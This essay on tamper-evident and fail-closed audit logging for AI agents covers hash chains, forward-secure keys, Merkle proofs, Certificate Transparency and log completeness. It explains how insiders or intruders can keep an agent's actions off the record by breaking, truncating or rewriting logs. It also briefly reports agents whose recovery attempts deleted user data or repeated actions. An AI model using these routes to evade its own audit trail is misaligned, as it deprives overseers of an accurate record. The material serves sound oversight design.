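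Windows has a blunt form of fail-closed logging, in which an administrator can set a computer to halt whenever it cannot write an event to its security log. This typically happens when the log is full and another setting forbids overwriting old entries. According to Microsoft's *Audit*, the reference page for this setting, two security certification schemes require that no auditable event occur while the log is down, and Microsoft chose to comply by stopping the whole machine. The setting is off by default, and Tenable's *Ensure 'Audit*, a check that follows a widely used security benchmark, tells administrators to keep it off.

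Microsoft warns of risks whether the setting is on or off. Someone might be able to deny an action that the log missed if the setting is off. Turning it on means an attacker can halt the server by flooding the log with sign-in attempts, and the abrupt halt may damage data beyond repair.

Recovery from the halt also depends on trusting the administrator. According to Tenable's *Audit*, only administrators can log on until someone resets the setting. The administrator clears the log, and Microsoft lists archiving it first as optional. A machine that halted to avoid missing one event can therefore return to service with its whole security log gone.

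### Ten actions a day

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, spread evenly, and the log is available 99.9% of the time. About 10 actions a day then fall within an outage. A fail-closed harness blocks those 10, and a fail-open harness lets them run unrecorded.

A second log helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. At 10,000 actions a day, about one action every 100 days would occur while both logs are down.

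In practice, a main log and its backup often share a disk, a network or a cloud account. If the backup also fails in one in ten of the main log's outages, the firm is back to one action a day, 100 times as many as if the logs failed independently.

Hanging writes can cancel the benefit of a second log. Suppose half of each log's downtime is errors and half is hangs, and the harness waits for a hanging log as Vault does. Each log then stalls the agent on its own 0.05% of the time, and together they stall it about 0.1% of the time. About 10 actions a day still have to wait, the same as with one log. A harness should therefore stop waiting after a short time and treat a hang as an error.

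The daily figure also doesn't show whether outages cluster. Availability of 99.9% could mean 86 seconds of downtime every day, or one outage of nearly nine hours a year. The long outage would affect about 3,650 actions in a row, perhaps including an entire project.

### When someone chooses the moment

These averages assume that outages are unrelated to what the agent is doing. If outages are random, a given email has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling into one. But if an employee wants to keep that email off the record and can cause an outage, the chance is close to certain. The log may still be available for 99.9% of that day, since that allows 86 seconds of downtime, which is enough to send an email.

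People can usually break a log without permission to manage it. The employee might fill the disk, unplug a cable or block the log server's address in a firewall. If the agent keeps running when logging fails (fail-open), anyone who can break the log can switch it off, even if the access rules deny them the official switch. The agent may have this power too. A coding agent with a command line could accidentally fill the disk by downloading a large dataset.

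A fail-closed harness removes most of the employee's incentive to break the log, because the agent won't send the email once logging fails. The employee can still stop everyone's work by breaking the log, which is a nuisance, but people will notice.

Letting the agent continue and sending an alert when logging fails is a reasonable compromise only if someone investigates the alerts. With a single log, ordinary faults would leave about 10 actions a day unrecorded, and the firm's staff would soon stop asking about them. With two independent logs, a gap would occur by chance only about once every 100 days, so staff could investigate each one, and two gaps in a week would look suspicious. This is a good reason to pay for the second log even if the agent never stops when logging fails.

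### The costs of stopping

The most obvious objection to fail-closed logging is that a small fault in the log stops the whole service. In Shaw's tests, which mostly involved 20-second faults, Oathpost refused 29,166 of 155,946 requests. A firm that depends on its agents may lose more from an hour without them than from an hour of missing log entries, most of which nobody would have read. But the firm itself bears the loss from an idle hour, while missing entries may harm a client or someone else who had no say in the choice. The firm can also make outages rarer by paying for a backup log.

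Attackers can also exploit the rule, as they can the Windows setting. The usual defences limit how much of the log one user or program can consume. HashiCorp advises giving a Vault log file its own disk partition so other programs cannot use up its space. Under another NIST enhancement, a system rejects or delays network traffic once the volume exceeds what the log can hold. These measures make it harder to flood the log, but an insider can still make logging fail by cutting a cable.

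The objection that applies most to agents is that stopping can leave a task half finished. An agent might have cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines what agents do after a block of their code fails with some of its changes already made. In 30 of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the agent's attempt to recover caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how the cases were sampled, the estimate is 24.6%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The others deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

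Those failures came from the agents' own code, and an agent that meets an explicit refusal might behave better. But a harness that refuses a call midway puts the agent in much the same position, and a one-in-four chance of harm is too high to ignore. The harness can reduce the risk by treating linked actions as a group, checking the log and reserving space before the first action. If the log still fails, the harness lets the agent finish the group using a local buffer, then stops it. A person, not the agent, should decide how to clean up whatever is left. Fail-open logging doesn't prevent every interruption, because agents also crash for other reasons, and recovery is harder without a record of what they had already done.

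Speed is a weaker objection than it looks. Xu's full software handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the fail-open version, but it also included recovery and sealed evidence, so logging accounts for only part of the difference. On the Windows machine, the median time per action rose by about 91 milliseconds, although the 95th percentile rose by 1.3 seconds. Users would seldom notice the median delay next to the model's own response time. Oathpost sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer on Shaw's laptop, far more than the average of about one every nine seconds needed for 10,000 actions a day. Larger deployments need measurements under their own load, a concern that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises.

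### Which actions should wait for the log

Fail-closed logging suits actions that nobody can undo and that someone outside the firm may later need to check. These include payments, external emails, deletions and changes to permissions. Reading confidential records also qualifies, because the user cannot unlearn what the agent found. Delaying most of these actions by a few minutes does little harm. Changes to the logging settings also qualify, and they should be recorded in a log that they do not affect.

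Fail-open logging suits actions where delay does more harm than a missing entry. An agent that revokes a stolen password or shuts down an overheating machine should not wait for logging to resume. Similarly, when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, NIST waives its rule that two people must approve the deletion of audit records. People may label ordinary work as urgent, so someone other than the person instructing the agent should write a short list of exempt actions in advance. Each unlogged action should still leave a gap marker.

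A lot of agent work is neither dangerous nor urgent. An agent that is drafting text, searching public websites or testing code on a copy can keep working and log to a local buffer, since an auditor would lose little even if the buffer disappeared. Command-line access is harder to handle. If the harness can't tell a harmless command from a destructive one, the safe choice is to treat every command as irreversible, and a coding agent would then do almost nothing while the log is down. That may be right for an agent with access to a company's live servers, but it would be pointless on a programmer's own laptop if nobody else has a claim to the record.

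A principal who can change an agent from fail-closed to fail-open, and can also unplug the log server, can have the agent act unrecorded without disabling the log. Permission to loosen the fail mode should therefore be as hard to get as permission to stop logging. Oathpost partly addresses this by allowing the policy for a particular agent to be stricter than the organisation's default but never looser, but it ships with fail-open as the default.

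## How later changes to a log can be made detectable

A fail-closed harness ensures that an entry exists before the agent acts, but whoever stores the log can still edit it later. Cryptography can expose the edit if someone else holds a small piece of evidence created before the edit was made. Designs differ mainly in what that evidence is and whom an auditor has to trust while the agent is running.

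### A chain of three entries

Suppose the firm's log for 4 March has three entries. The agent opens a list of overdue accounts (entry 1), queries the customer database (entry 2) and emails the results (entry 3). In a hash chain, the harness stores a hash with each entry, and each hash also covers the one before it:

```
h1 = H(start, entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

Here H is a hash function and "start" is a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the three hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

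Suppose an administrator edits entry 2 so that the query seems to have returned 12 customers instead of 212. The hash of the edited entry no longer matches h2. If the administrator replaces h2 as well, h3 no longer matches, because the harness computed it from the old h2. To hide a change, the administrator therefore has to replace every hash from the edited entry to the end of the log.

An owner who holds the whole log can easily do this by deleting entry 2, moving the email up to second place and computing a new hash for it, H(h1, entry 3). The result is a valid chain of two entries, so an auditor who has only the file will find nothing wrong. Signatures don't prevent this if the owner also holds the signing key. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a logging library that recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events per second on one processor core. At that speed, the owner of a log with 10,000 entries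 a day could rebuild a year of it in under a minute and a half.

An auditor can catch the owner only if someone else kept the original h3. Because h3 depends on all three entries, it can serve as a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the contents of a log at one moment. Similarly, checking the hash chain of the agent authorisation service in *aiAuthZ* (2026) exposes ordinary edits and deletions, but if a privileged user rewrites the entire table, an auditor needs a hash stored elsewhere to detect it.

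### Keys that the logging machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to protect a log on an untrusted machine that has only occasional contact with a trusted one, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank. The untrusted machine starts out uncompromised, but an attacker may later take control of it. It therefore authenticates each log entry with a new key and destroys that key immediately afterwards, so that the attacker cannot find it.

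Before the first entry, U generates a random starting key, A[0], and sends it to T, encrypted and signed. T confirms receipt and then has a record that the log exists, so an attacker cannot delete the whole file and pretend that U never started one.

U then writes each entry j in six steps. D[j] is the data, such as the details of a database query, and W[j] is the type of entry. MAC stands for message authentication code.

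```
1. K[j]   = hash("Encryption Key", W[j], A[j])       key to encrypt this entry
2. Y[j]   = hash(Y[j-1], encrypt(K[j], D[j]), W[j])  next link in the hash chain
3. Z[j]   = MAC(A[j], Y[j])                          code that authenticates the link
4. L[j]   = W[j], encrypt(K[j], D[j]), Y[j], Z[j]    the entry as U stores it
5. A[j+1] = hash("Increment Hash", A[j])             key for the next entry
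6. erase A[j] and K[j]
```

The protection comes from the last two steps. U can easily compute A[4] from A[3], but nobody can feasibly work backwards from A[4] to A[3]. Suppose an attacker captures U just after it has logged the email in entry 3, and wants to hide the query in entry 2. Changing entry 2 changes Y[2] and Y[3], so the attacker needs new codes for both. Those codes require A[2] and A[3], but U has erased both keys and holds only A[4]. T can still compute every key by hashing forward from A[0], so it will detect any code that does not match. If the attacker captures U before it has finished erasing A[3], entry 3 is unprotected.

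Cryptographers call this property *forward integrity*, meaning that someone who breaks into the machine cannot change earlier entries undetected. T can also give an auditor the encryption keys for only some types of entry. The auditor can then read those entries but cannot forge any, because K[j] does not reveal A[j]. When the log is complete, U writes a closing entry and erases its last key, after which nobody can lengthen or shorten the log undetected.

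Schneier and Kelsey set three limits on any scheme of this kind:

- It cannot protect entries written after the capture, because U will then log whatever the attacker wants.
- It is unnecessary if U has a constant, reliable and fast connection to T, because U can simply send T each entry as it happens.
- It can detect deletion but not prevent it, and it detects deletion only if U eventually contacts T again.

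The need for a connection is easier to meet today than in 1998 because most agents already depend on a network connection to a model provider. Their harnesses could usually stream the log to another machine too. For these agents, disappearing keys are mainly useful for protecting log entries that the harness stores locally while the log server is unreachable.

Schneier and Kelsey also mention that an attacker who captures the machine can leave the old entries alone and keep logging as if nothing had happened. A log that passes every check therefore does not prove that the machine was still uncompromised at any particular time.

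### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires hardware that can write but not erase. They suggest writable CD-ROMs, WORM (write once, read many) disks and paper. They note that Clifford Stoll, who wrote a book about tracking a computer intruder, had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

Today a firm is more likely to use locked cloud storage, such as Google Cloud's log buckets, and has to trust the provider to enforce the lock. *aiAuthZ* proposes a cheaper variant in which the operator puts only the latest hash into locked storage. The operator can still delete the entries but cannot replace them with a different history that matches the locked hash.

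Hashes are still needed when logs are kept in write-once storage. A firm that controls two write-once buckets could keep an accurate log in one and a flattering log in the other, then show the auditor the flattering one. Both would be genuine write-once records. The auditor needs a hash commitment made at the time of the events to know which log the firm was keeping then.

### Cutting off the end of a log

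Ten years after Schneier and Kelsey published their scheme, Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* pointed out two attacks on it. Both exploit the time between U's contacts with T.

In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the most recent entries, which often contain evidence of the break-in. Suppose U sends its log to T every midnight, and an intruder who breaks in at 3 pm deletes everything after 2 pm. The intruder cannot add new entries after the cut, because U has erased the keys for that position. But the remaining entries still pass verification, and T has no record of how many there should be, so it cannot distinguish the shortened log from one in which U recorded nothing after 2 pm.

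U could prevent this by writing entries at a fixed rate, so that T would notice if any were missing. Ma and Tsudik object that most logging is triggered by events, which happen at irregular times, and that a fixed rate would waste the machine's capacity. The objection is weak for an agent, because an empty entry every minute adds only 1,440 entries a day and would let T detect any cut longer than about a minute.

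The other attack delays detection. An auditor who reads the log while it is still on U recomputes the chain of Y values and sends T only the last Y and its code to check. An intruder who captured U after entry 50 can alter entry 20 and recompute every later Y, leaving the codes on entries 20 to 50 wrong. But the intruder has the keys from entry 51 onwards, so if the last entry is entry 60, its code is valid and T reports that the log is sound. T detects the change only when it receives the complete log and checks every code.

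Ma and Tsudik replace the separate codes with one running code for the whole log. After each entry, U folds a new code into it:

```
running[i] = H(running[i-1], MAC(A[i], L[i]))
```

U then erases the new code and the key, and keeps only the latest running code. To delete the last ten entries undetected, an intruder needs the running code from before they were added, which U has overwritten. An auditor who holds the starting key can check the log without asking T. But that auditor could also forge a log and deceive other auditors, so U keeps a second running code, with a different starting key, that only T can check.

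A version with public-key signatures lets anyone check the log without being able to forge it. It was slower, taking 5.6 to 30 milliseconds per entry on a 2008 laptop. In *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, Hartung (2017) broke two of the three signature schemes that Ma and Tsudik had tested, although both had security proofs.

The logging program journald, which most Linux distributions install by default, has offered a form of forward integrity since 2012. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found that an intruder had always been able to forge or cut off old entries without the checking tool detecting it. The developers have since merged fixes for the two more serious flaws. A firm that designs its own scheme for agents should expect to make similar mistakes.

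### Proofs from a logger that nobody trusts

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logger may be dishonest from the start. Clients send events to the logger, which stores them, and auditors check its work. In the firm's case, the harness is a client and the log server is the logger. After each event, the logger signs and publishes a commitment to the whole log so far. The client must pass this commitment to an auditor immediately, so that the client and the logger cannot later conspire to remove the event.

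An auditor can then demand two kinds of proof. A *membership proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log that a commitment describes. An *incremental proof* shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. To keep the proofs short, the logger arranges its hashes in a tree, known as a Merkle tree, instead of a chain:

```
                        root
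                /                  \
           h(1-4)                  h(5-8)
          /      \                /      \
      h(1-2)    h(3-4)        h(5-6)    h(7-8)
      /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
     1     2   3     4       5     6   7     8
```

The logger hashes each of the eight entries at the bottom, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left. This top hash, the root, is the commitment. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

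Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to check whether entry 3 is in the log. The logger sends entry 3, the hash of entry 4, h(1-2) and h(5-8). The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines it with the hash of entry 4 to get h(3-4), combines that with h(1-2) to get h(1-4), and combines that with h(5-8) to compute a root. If this matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log. The proof needed three hashes for eight entries, and the auditor did not need to see the other seven.

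An incremental proof can be even shorter. When the log had four entries, its commitment was h(1-4). Now that it has eight, the logger sends h(5-8), and the auditor checks that the two hashes combine to give the new root. If the owner has dropped entry 2 since then, the left half of the tree has a different hash, and the owner cannot feasibly find a right-half hash that combines with the old commitment to give the new root. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

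### Why the proof is so short

Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it, so the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. Eight entries need three hashes because 8 is 2 to the power of 3, and doubling the log adds only one more. A log of 80 million entries needs 27, because 2 to the power of 26 is about 67 million and 2 to the power of 27 is about 134 million.

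To connect an entry to the latest commitment in a hash chain, by contrast, the logger has to send every hash in between. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, that means 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB at 20 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's tree-based prototype needed about 3 KB. This is more than 27 hashes alone would take, because a proof may need two paths through the tree and the prototype stored 20 bytes of searchable labels with every hash.

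They tested the prototype by replaying 4 million log entries from their department's servers 20 times. It added 1,750 entries per second, and signing the commitments took 83% of the processor time. It could add 10,500 per second if other processors did the signing. The servers had produced about ten per second. The tree took up almost as much disk space as the log, 13.6 GB against 14.0 GB.

The prototype produced 8,600 membership proofs per second for recent entries still in memory, but only 32 per second for entries chosen at random from the whole log, because it had to fetch those from disk. At that rate, an investigator who wants proofs for a few hundred old actions would wait several seconds.

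### Auditors who compare notes

A dishonest logger can keep two logs, each internally consistent and with valid proofs, and show one to the client and the other to the auditor. Someone can detect this only by obtaining a commitment from each log and asking the logger to prove that one log extends the other, which the logger cannot do.

Auditors therefore have to exchange the commitments they receive, or the logger has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. At least one auditor must be honest. If nobody keeps the old commitments, the tree protects the log no better than the chain of three entries. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to logs of this kind, warns that an operator could then alter a record and recalculate the whole tree without detection.

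An agent's auditor should check every commitment, which takes few resources because each proof is only a few kilobytes. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could check a random selection, since a logger that tampers regularly would almost certainly be found out. If auditors check 5% of commitments, the chance that 100 separate acts of tampering all escape detection is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. But a principal may want to hide only one email. If removing it affects a single commitment, the chance of escape is 95%.

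### Deleting old entries honestly

A plain hash chain makes it awkward to delete old entries, even for privacy reasons, because an auditor cannot tell a routine deletion from a cover-up. Crosby and Wallach offer a method for this problem that they call safe deletion.

Suppose the firm must keep its records of external emails but may delete everything else after a month. The harness marks each external email entry "keep" when submitting it. The logger copies the mark up the tree, so that any branch containing a marked entry is marked too. The commitment covers these marks. After a month, the logger deletes the unmarked branches and keeps one hash for each. An auditor can see that a deleted branch had no mark, and therefore contained no external email, without learning what was in it.

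In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the entries from a single server. This removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree, and took 14 seconds. They had to choose the labels when they created the log, so a firm would have to decide at the start what it may later delete. Auditors also have to check the commitments from a stretch of the log before it is deleted, because the logger cannot produce proofs for them afterwards.

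A principal could use safe deletion to shorten a log's retention period and still show that nothing else was deleted. But the proof depends on which entries the harness marks. If the harness fails to mark an embarrassing email, the logger can delete it and still produce a valid proof.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system of this kind protects website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site, and hundreds of companies, called certificate authorities, can issue one for any site. In July 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Nobody noticed until late August, after attackers had used it against many users in Iran.

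In *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016) explain how public logs make such certificates visible. Someone, usually the authority, submits each certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time and adds it to a tree much like Crosby and Wallach's. Monitors download all new entries and look for certificates that a site's owner never requested. Auditors check that the operator has kept its promises and that each new commitment extends the last. In September 2015, Google's staff used the logs to discover two unrequested certificates within three days of their issue.

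Dowling and colleagues proved that, if the hash function is sound, an operator cannot present two different sets of entries under one commitment or pass off a rewritten log as an extension of the old one. They also proved that, if nobody can forge the operator's signature, a dishonest monitor cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry that the operator did include. This should appeal to a principal who worries about false accusations, because the same commitments that would expose tampering can also disprove a charge of it.

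No proof can force a certificate authority to submit a certificate to a log. Certificate Transparency relies on browsers for this, since they can reject any certificate that lacks a log's signed promise to include it. But a recipient's mail server will accept an agent's email whether or not anyone has logged it.

Accidents have also broken these logs. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four of the failures, the operator had signed contradictory commitments. One operator, Venafi, explained in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that it had hurried to restore service after an outage at Amazon without first checking its backup for consistency. Ayer attributes two failures to cosmic rays and one to a security compromise, and lists no case of deliberate rewriting, although the causes of four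 are uncertain.

Even a one-bit change to a log can be detected. O'Brien (2021) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that a single bit changed in one stored hash, in a log with more than 65 million entries. Google's monitoring and several outsiders detected the change. Repairing the log would have meant finding an entry that matched the corrupted hash, which isn't feasible, so Google retired the log.

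These cases are good evidence that outsiders who hold commitments detect even tiny changes. They also show that a failed check is weak evidence of fraud. A firm whose agent log fails the check may have tampered with it, restored a bad backup or had a faulty disk. To tell these apart, an auditor needs a separate copy of the entries as well as the hashes.

Certificate Transparency is still in use and still changing. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of free certificates, announced that in February 2026 it would shut down its logs that use the original interface and run only a newer type (Aas 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). The design also works for other records. PunkGo, described in *Right to History* (2026), uses the same kind of tree to record the actions of AI agents.

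### Whom each design trusts

| Design | Who has to be honest | What an outsider has to hold | What a principal who runs the harness from the start can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash chain | The log's owner, always | Nothing | Rewrite any entry at any time |
| Schneier and Kelsey | The logging machine, until an attacker captures it | The starting key | Keep a copy of the starting key and rewrite any entry that the trusted machine has not yet received |
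| Crosby and Wallach | The client while it submits an event, and at least one auditor | The published commitments | Submit false entries or none, but not change them after the commitment |

Schneier and Kelsey had in mind thieves and hackers who arrive after the machine has erased its old keys. But the firm's own administrator can copy A[0] before the first entry, then use it to compute every later key and produce a false log that passes all of T's checks. Schneier and Kelsey list a computer "under the control of a marginally-trusted person" among their scheme's possible uses, but that use only works if the hardware keeps the keys from that person. They recommend combining the scheme with tamper-resistant machines and regular inspections.

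Crosby and Wallach do not assume that the logger is honest, but they still trust the client when it submits an event. That trust is misplaced when the client is a harness that the principal controls, because the principal can have it submit a false entry, which the tree will then preserve. Zhao notes that no signature, chain or checkpoint can reveal an action that the harness never logged.

Neither design was built for a principal who controls the harness from the first entry. Published commitments still restrict such a principal, because they force an early decision about whether to falsify an entry. Deleting an entry in June is attractive because the principal already knows what the auditor is asking about. If the harness publishes a commitment every few minutes, the principal has to decide on 4 March whether to falsify the query, before anybody has complained. Someone who plans a fraud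 in advance can still do this, but someone who discovers afterwards that the agent made a mistake is too late, and such mistakes are probably much more common than planned fraud.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a recorder for agents. Each entry covers the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also identifies the documents the agent consulted, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task.

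The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a tree for every batch of 100. It then combines the root of the new tree, M[t], with the result for the previous batch:

```
R[t] = H(M[t], R[t-1])
```

It publishes only the 32-byte R[t] on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next result no longer matches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues made four kinds of change at ten places in a log of 10,000 synthetic events, and measured how often each layer exposed them:

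| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing an alternative history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions at one of the ten positions, the last entry, because no later hash depends on it. The high scores in the first three rows apply to an intruder who changes entries but leaves the other hashes alone. The last row covers an owner who recomputes everything. The local layers failed to detect this alternative history, and only the outside commitments exposed it.

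The protection adds little time or storage per event. The full recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to prepare a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. A replay of five real coding runs, with only 38 events in total, showed a similar pattern.

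Publishing commitments for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so real costs will vary. A firm with 10,000 events a day would pay about 23 cents a day on the cheaper chain and publish a commitment every 14 minutes. Batches of ten would cut the interval to under a minute and a half and raise the cost to $2.30 a day.

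The interval between commitments matters because the principal can rewrite any entry made since the last one. A principal could also delay publishing a commitment to gain more time, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge, so someone outside has to watch for late commitments. The blockchain holds no log entries, so if the firm loses or destroys its files, the auditor can prove that a log existed but cannot read it.

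Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a firm's internal audits. If a firm and its client can agree on an auditor in advance, a public log or a timestamping service may be a simpler and cheaper place for a commitment than a blockchain. The researchers see a blockchain as justified when the parties have not agreed on an auditor before a dispute begins. They argue for these choices but did not test the alternatives against their own system.

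### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents to the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is still an early proposal. The IETF listed the March draft as an individual submission that no part of the organisation had adopted, and the August revision expires in February 2027.

Each record contains the hash of the one before it:

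```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and its result is 64 characters long in hex. JCS is a set of rules for writing a record in exactly one way. Without it, two programs could store the same facts with the fields in different orders, get different hashes and wrongly report tampering.

The draft estimates that hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per record. A signed timestamp from an outside service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so Sharif recommends requesting one per batch of records. An agent that writes 10,000 records a day would need up to 7.2 GB to store a year's records, before compression.

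At the end of each session, the agent's log gets a closing record with one hash that covers the whole session. Sharif recommends, but does not require, storing this hash in a separate system and having someone other than the agent's operator run an append-only copy of the log. A firm could therefore follow the format, keep every file and hash to itself, and rewrite the log as easily as the owner of the three-entry chain could. Long sessions are another weakness, because an agent that runs for a week would produce its session hash only at the end.

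The draft handles erasure with "tombstones". If a customer demands that personal data be deleted, the operator replaces the record with a tombstone that keeps its identifier, time and original hash. Changing the record breaks the chain at that point, but the checking program accepts the break because the tombstone contains the old hash. The operator could do the same to any awkward record and give data protection as the reason. An auditor would see that the agent had called a tool at 10:01 and that someone had erased the details, but could not check whether a customer had asked for the erasure.

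*aiAuthZ* lets the operator erase a record's contents without breaking the chain, because the chain covers a hash of the contents instead of the contents themselves. The system adds an entry recording the erasure, and the record of what the service allowed or refused remains.

A hash kept after the data is erased can still reveal that data. Sharif's draft says nobody can recover the original from its hash, but this holds only if the original is hard to guess. Someone with a list of the firm's customers could hash each email address and look for a match. Keyed hashes, such as the ones Vault uses in its logs, prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

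## Why an unaltered log can still be missing events

Hashes, signatures and commitments protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. They don't ensure its *completeness*, meaning that the log has an entry for every event of the relevant kind. If the harness never logs an action, the principal has no entry to delete later, and the omission leaves no broken link in the hash chain for an auditor to detect.

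Financial auditors face the same problem with company accounts. As Zhao explains, they check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the accounts leave anything out. To look for omissions, they start from an outside source, such as a confirmation from a third party, and trace it into the books. Starting from the books would not work, because an omitted event has no entry to check.

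### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

In Zhao's example, the firm's rule requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment that its agent sends. The firm claims that this happened for every such email in March. The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks. It lists three of these emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the agent's account.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Although the authorization server has no approval for this email, the auditor cannot conclude that the agent broke the rule, because the firm's claim covers only emails the agent sent. Zhao calls the email "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

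An auditor also needs a complete log to prove a violation. On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's own log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval, so the email broke the rule. No surviving record contains an approval for another email, but the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, so that approval may have existed.

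The same ambiguity affects whole stages of a run, such as retries and approvals. Nian and colleagues measure the share of stages that appear in a record, but note that this measure cannot distinguish a stage that never happened from one that went unrecorded. They suggest that markers at the start and end of each stage might help, but a harness that can leave out a stage can also leave out its markers.

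### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that taking more care with a self-written log cannot fix this. The proof uses a simple model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may omit actions but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party cannot change its records.

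The auditor applies a rule that returns one of three verdicts on the firm's claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Consider two possible histories of March:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | A, B | A, B, C |
| Emails a person approved | A, B | A, B |
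| The firm's claim | True | False |
| Entries in the agent's log | A, B | A, B |
| Signatures, hash chain and outside commitments | Valid | Valid |
| Entries in the gateway's log | A, B | A, B, C |

The argument then takes four steps:

1. The agent's log is identical in both histories, because the harness left out email C.
2. A rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict in both.
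3. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1.
4. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

The number of emails makes no difference. Whatever log the firm hands over, the harness could have left out one more unapproved email. A sound rule that uses only the firm's own records can therefore never support the claim.

Signatures do not reveal that email C is missing from the log, because the harness signs the same two entries in both histories. A commitment held by an outsider does not reveal it either, because email C never had an entry to delete.

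Refuting the claim is much easier. If the records establish that the agent sent an email, and a complete approval log has no approval for it, the claim is false regardless of how many other emails the agent sent. The agent's own log may supply part of the evidence, as it did for the email to the press address. A self-written log can therefore provide evidence of a violation but can never prove that there were none, so a dishonest firm has a reason to leave its violations out.

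This result has two limits. Zhao requires a rule that is never wrong and sets sampling aside, but real auditors use sampling and accept some risk of error. They may reasonably believe a log from a firm that had no motive to hide anything. Zhao also proves only what is necessary to support a claim, and does not show that a second record is enough. If the agent can upload files to a website as well as email them, the gateway's log may list every email and still miss the leaked document.

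### When the second writer is wrong

The gateway in this example is a *second writer*, a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. Zhao assumes that second writers are accurate. If they are not, the consequences depend on the kind of error:

| What goes wrong | What the auditor may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| The gateway fails to log a delivery | That the agent's log is complete |
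| The gateway attributes a person's email to the agent | That the agent broke the rule |
| The authorization server loses an approval | That nobody approved an email |
| The second writer colludes with the firm | Whatever the firm wants |

Collusion brings back the original problem. If the IT department removes email C from the gateway's log at the firm's request, both logs list only A and B, and the auditor again cannot tell the two histories apart. This is a risk in Zhao's example, where one management controls all three logs. But collusion requires more people, and each of them could later reveal it.

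The argument is also weaker if the audited party can invent entries. An entry in the agent's own log would then no longer prove that the agent did anything, and the auditor would need the second writer to confirm that too. A firm might want to invent an entry, for example to report a safety check that never took place.

A second record can also be accurate but cover less than it appears to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that computed hashes of the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, its tool had stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A hash of a truncated page is valid, and a signature on it would be too, but it is evidence only about the part the tool read.

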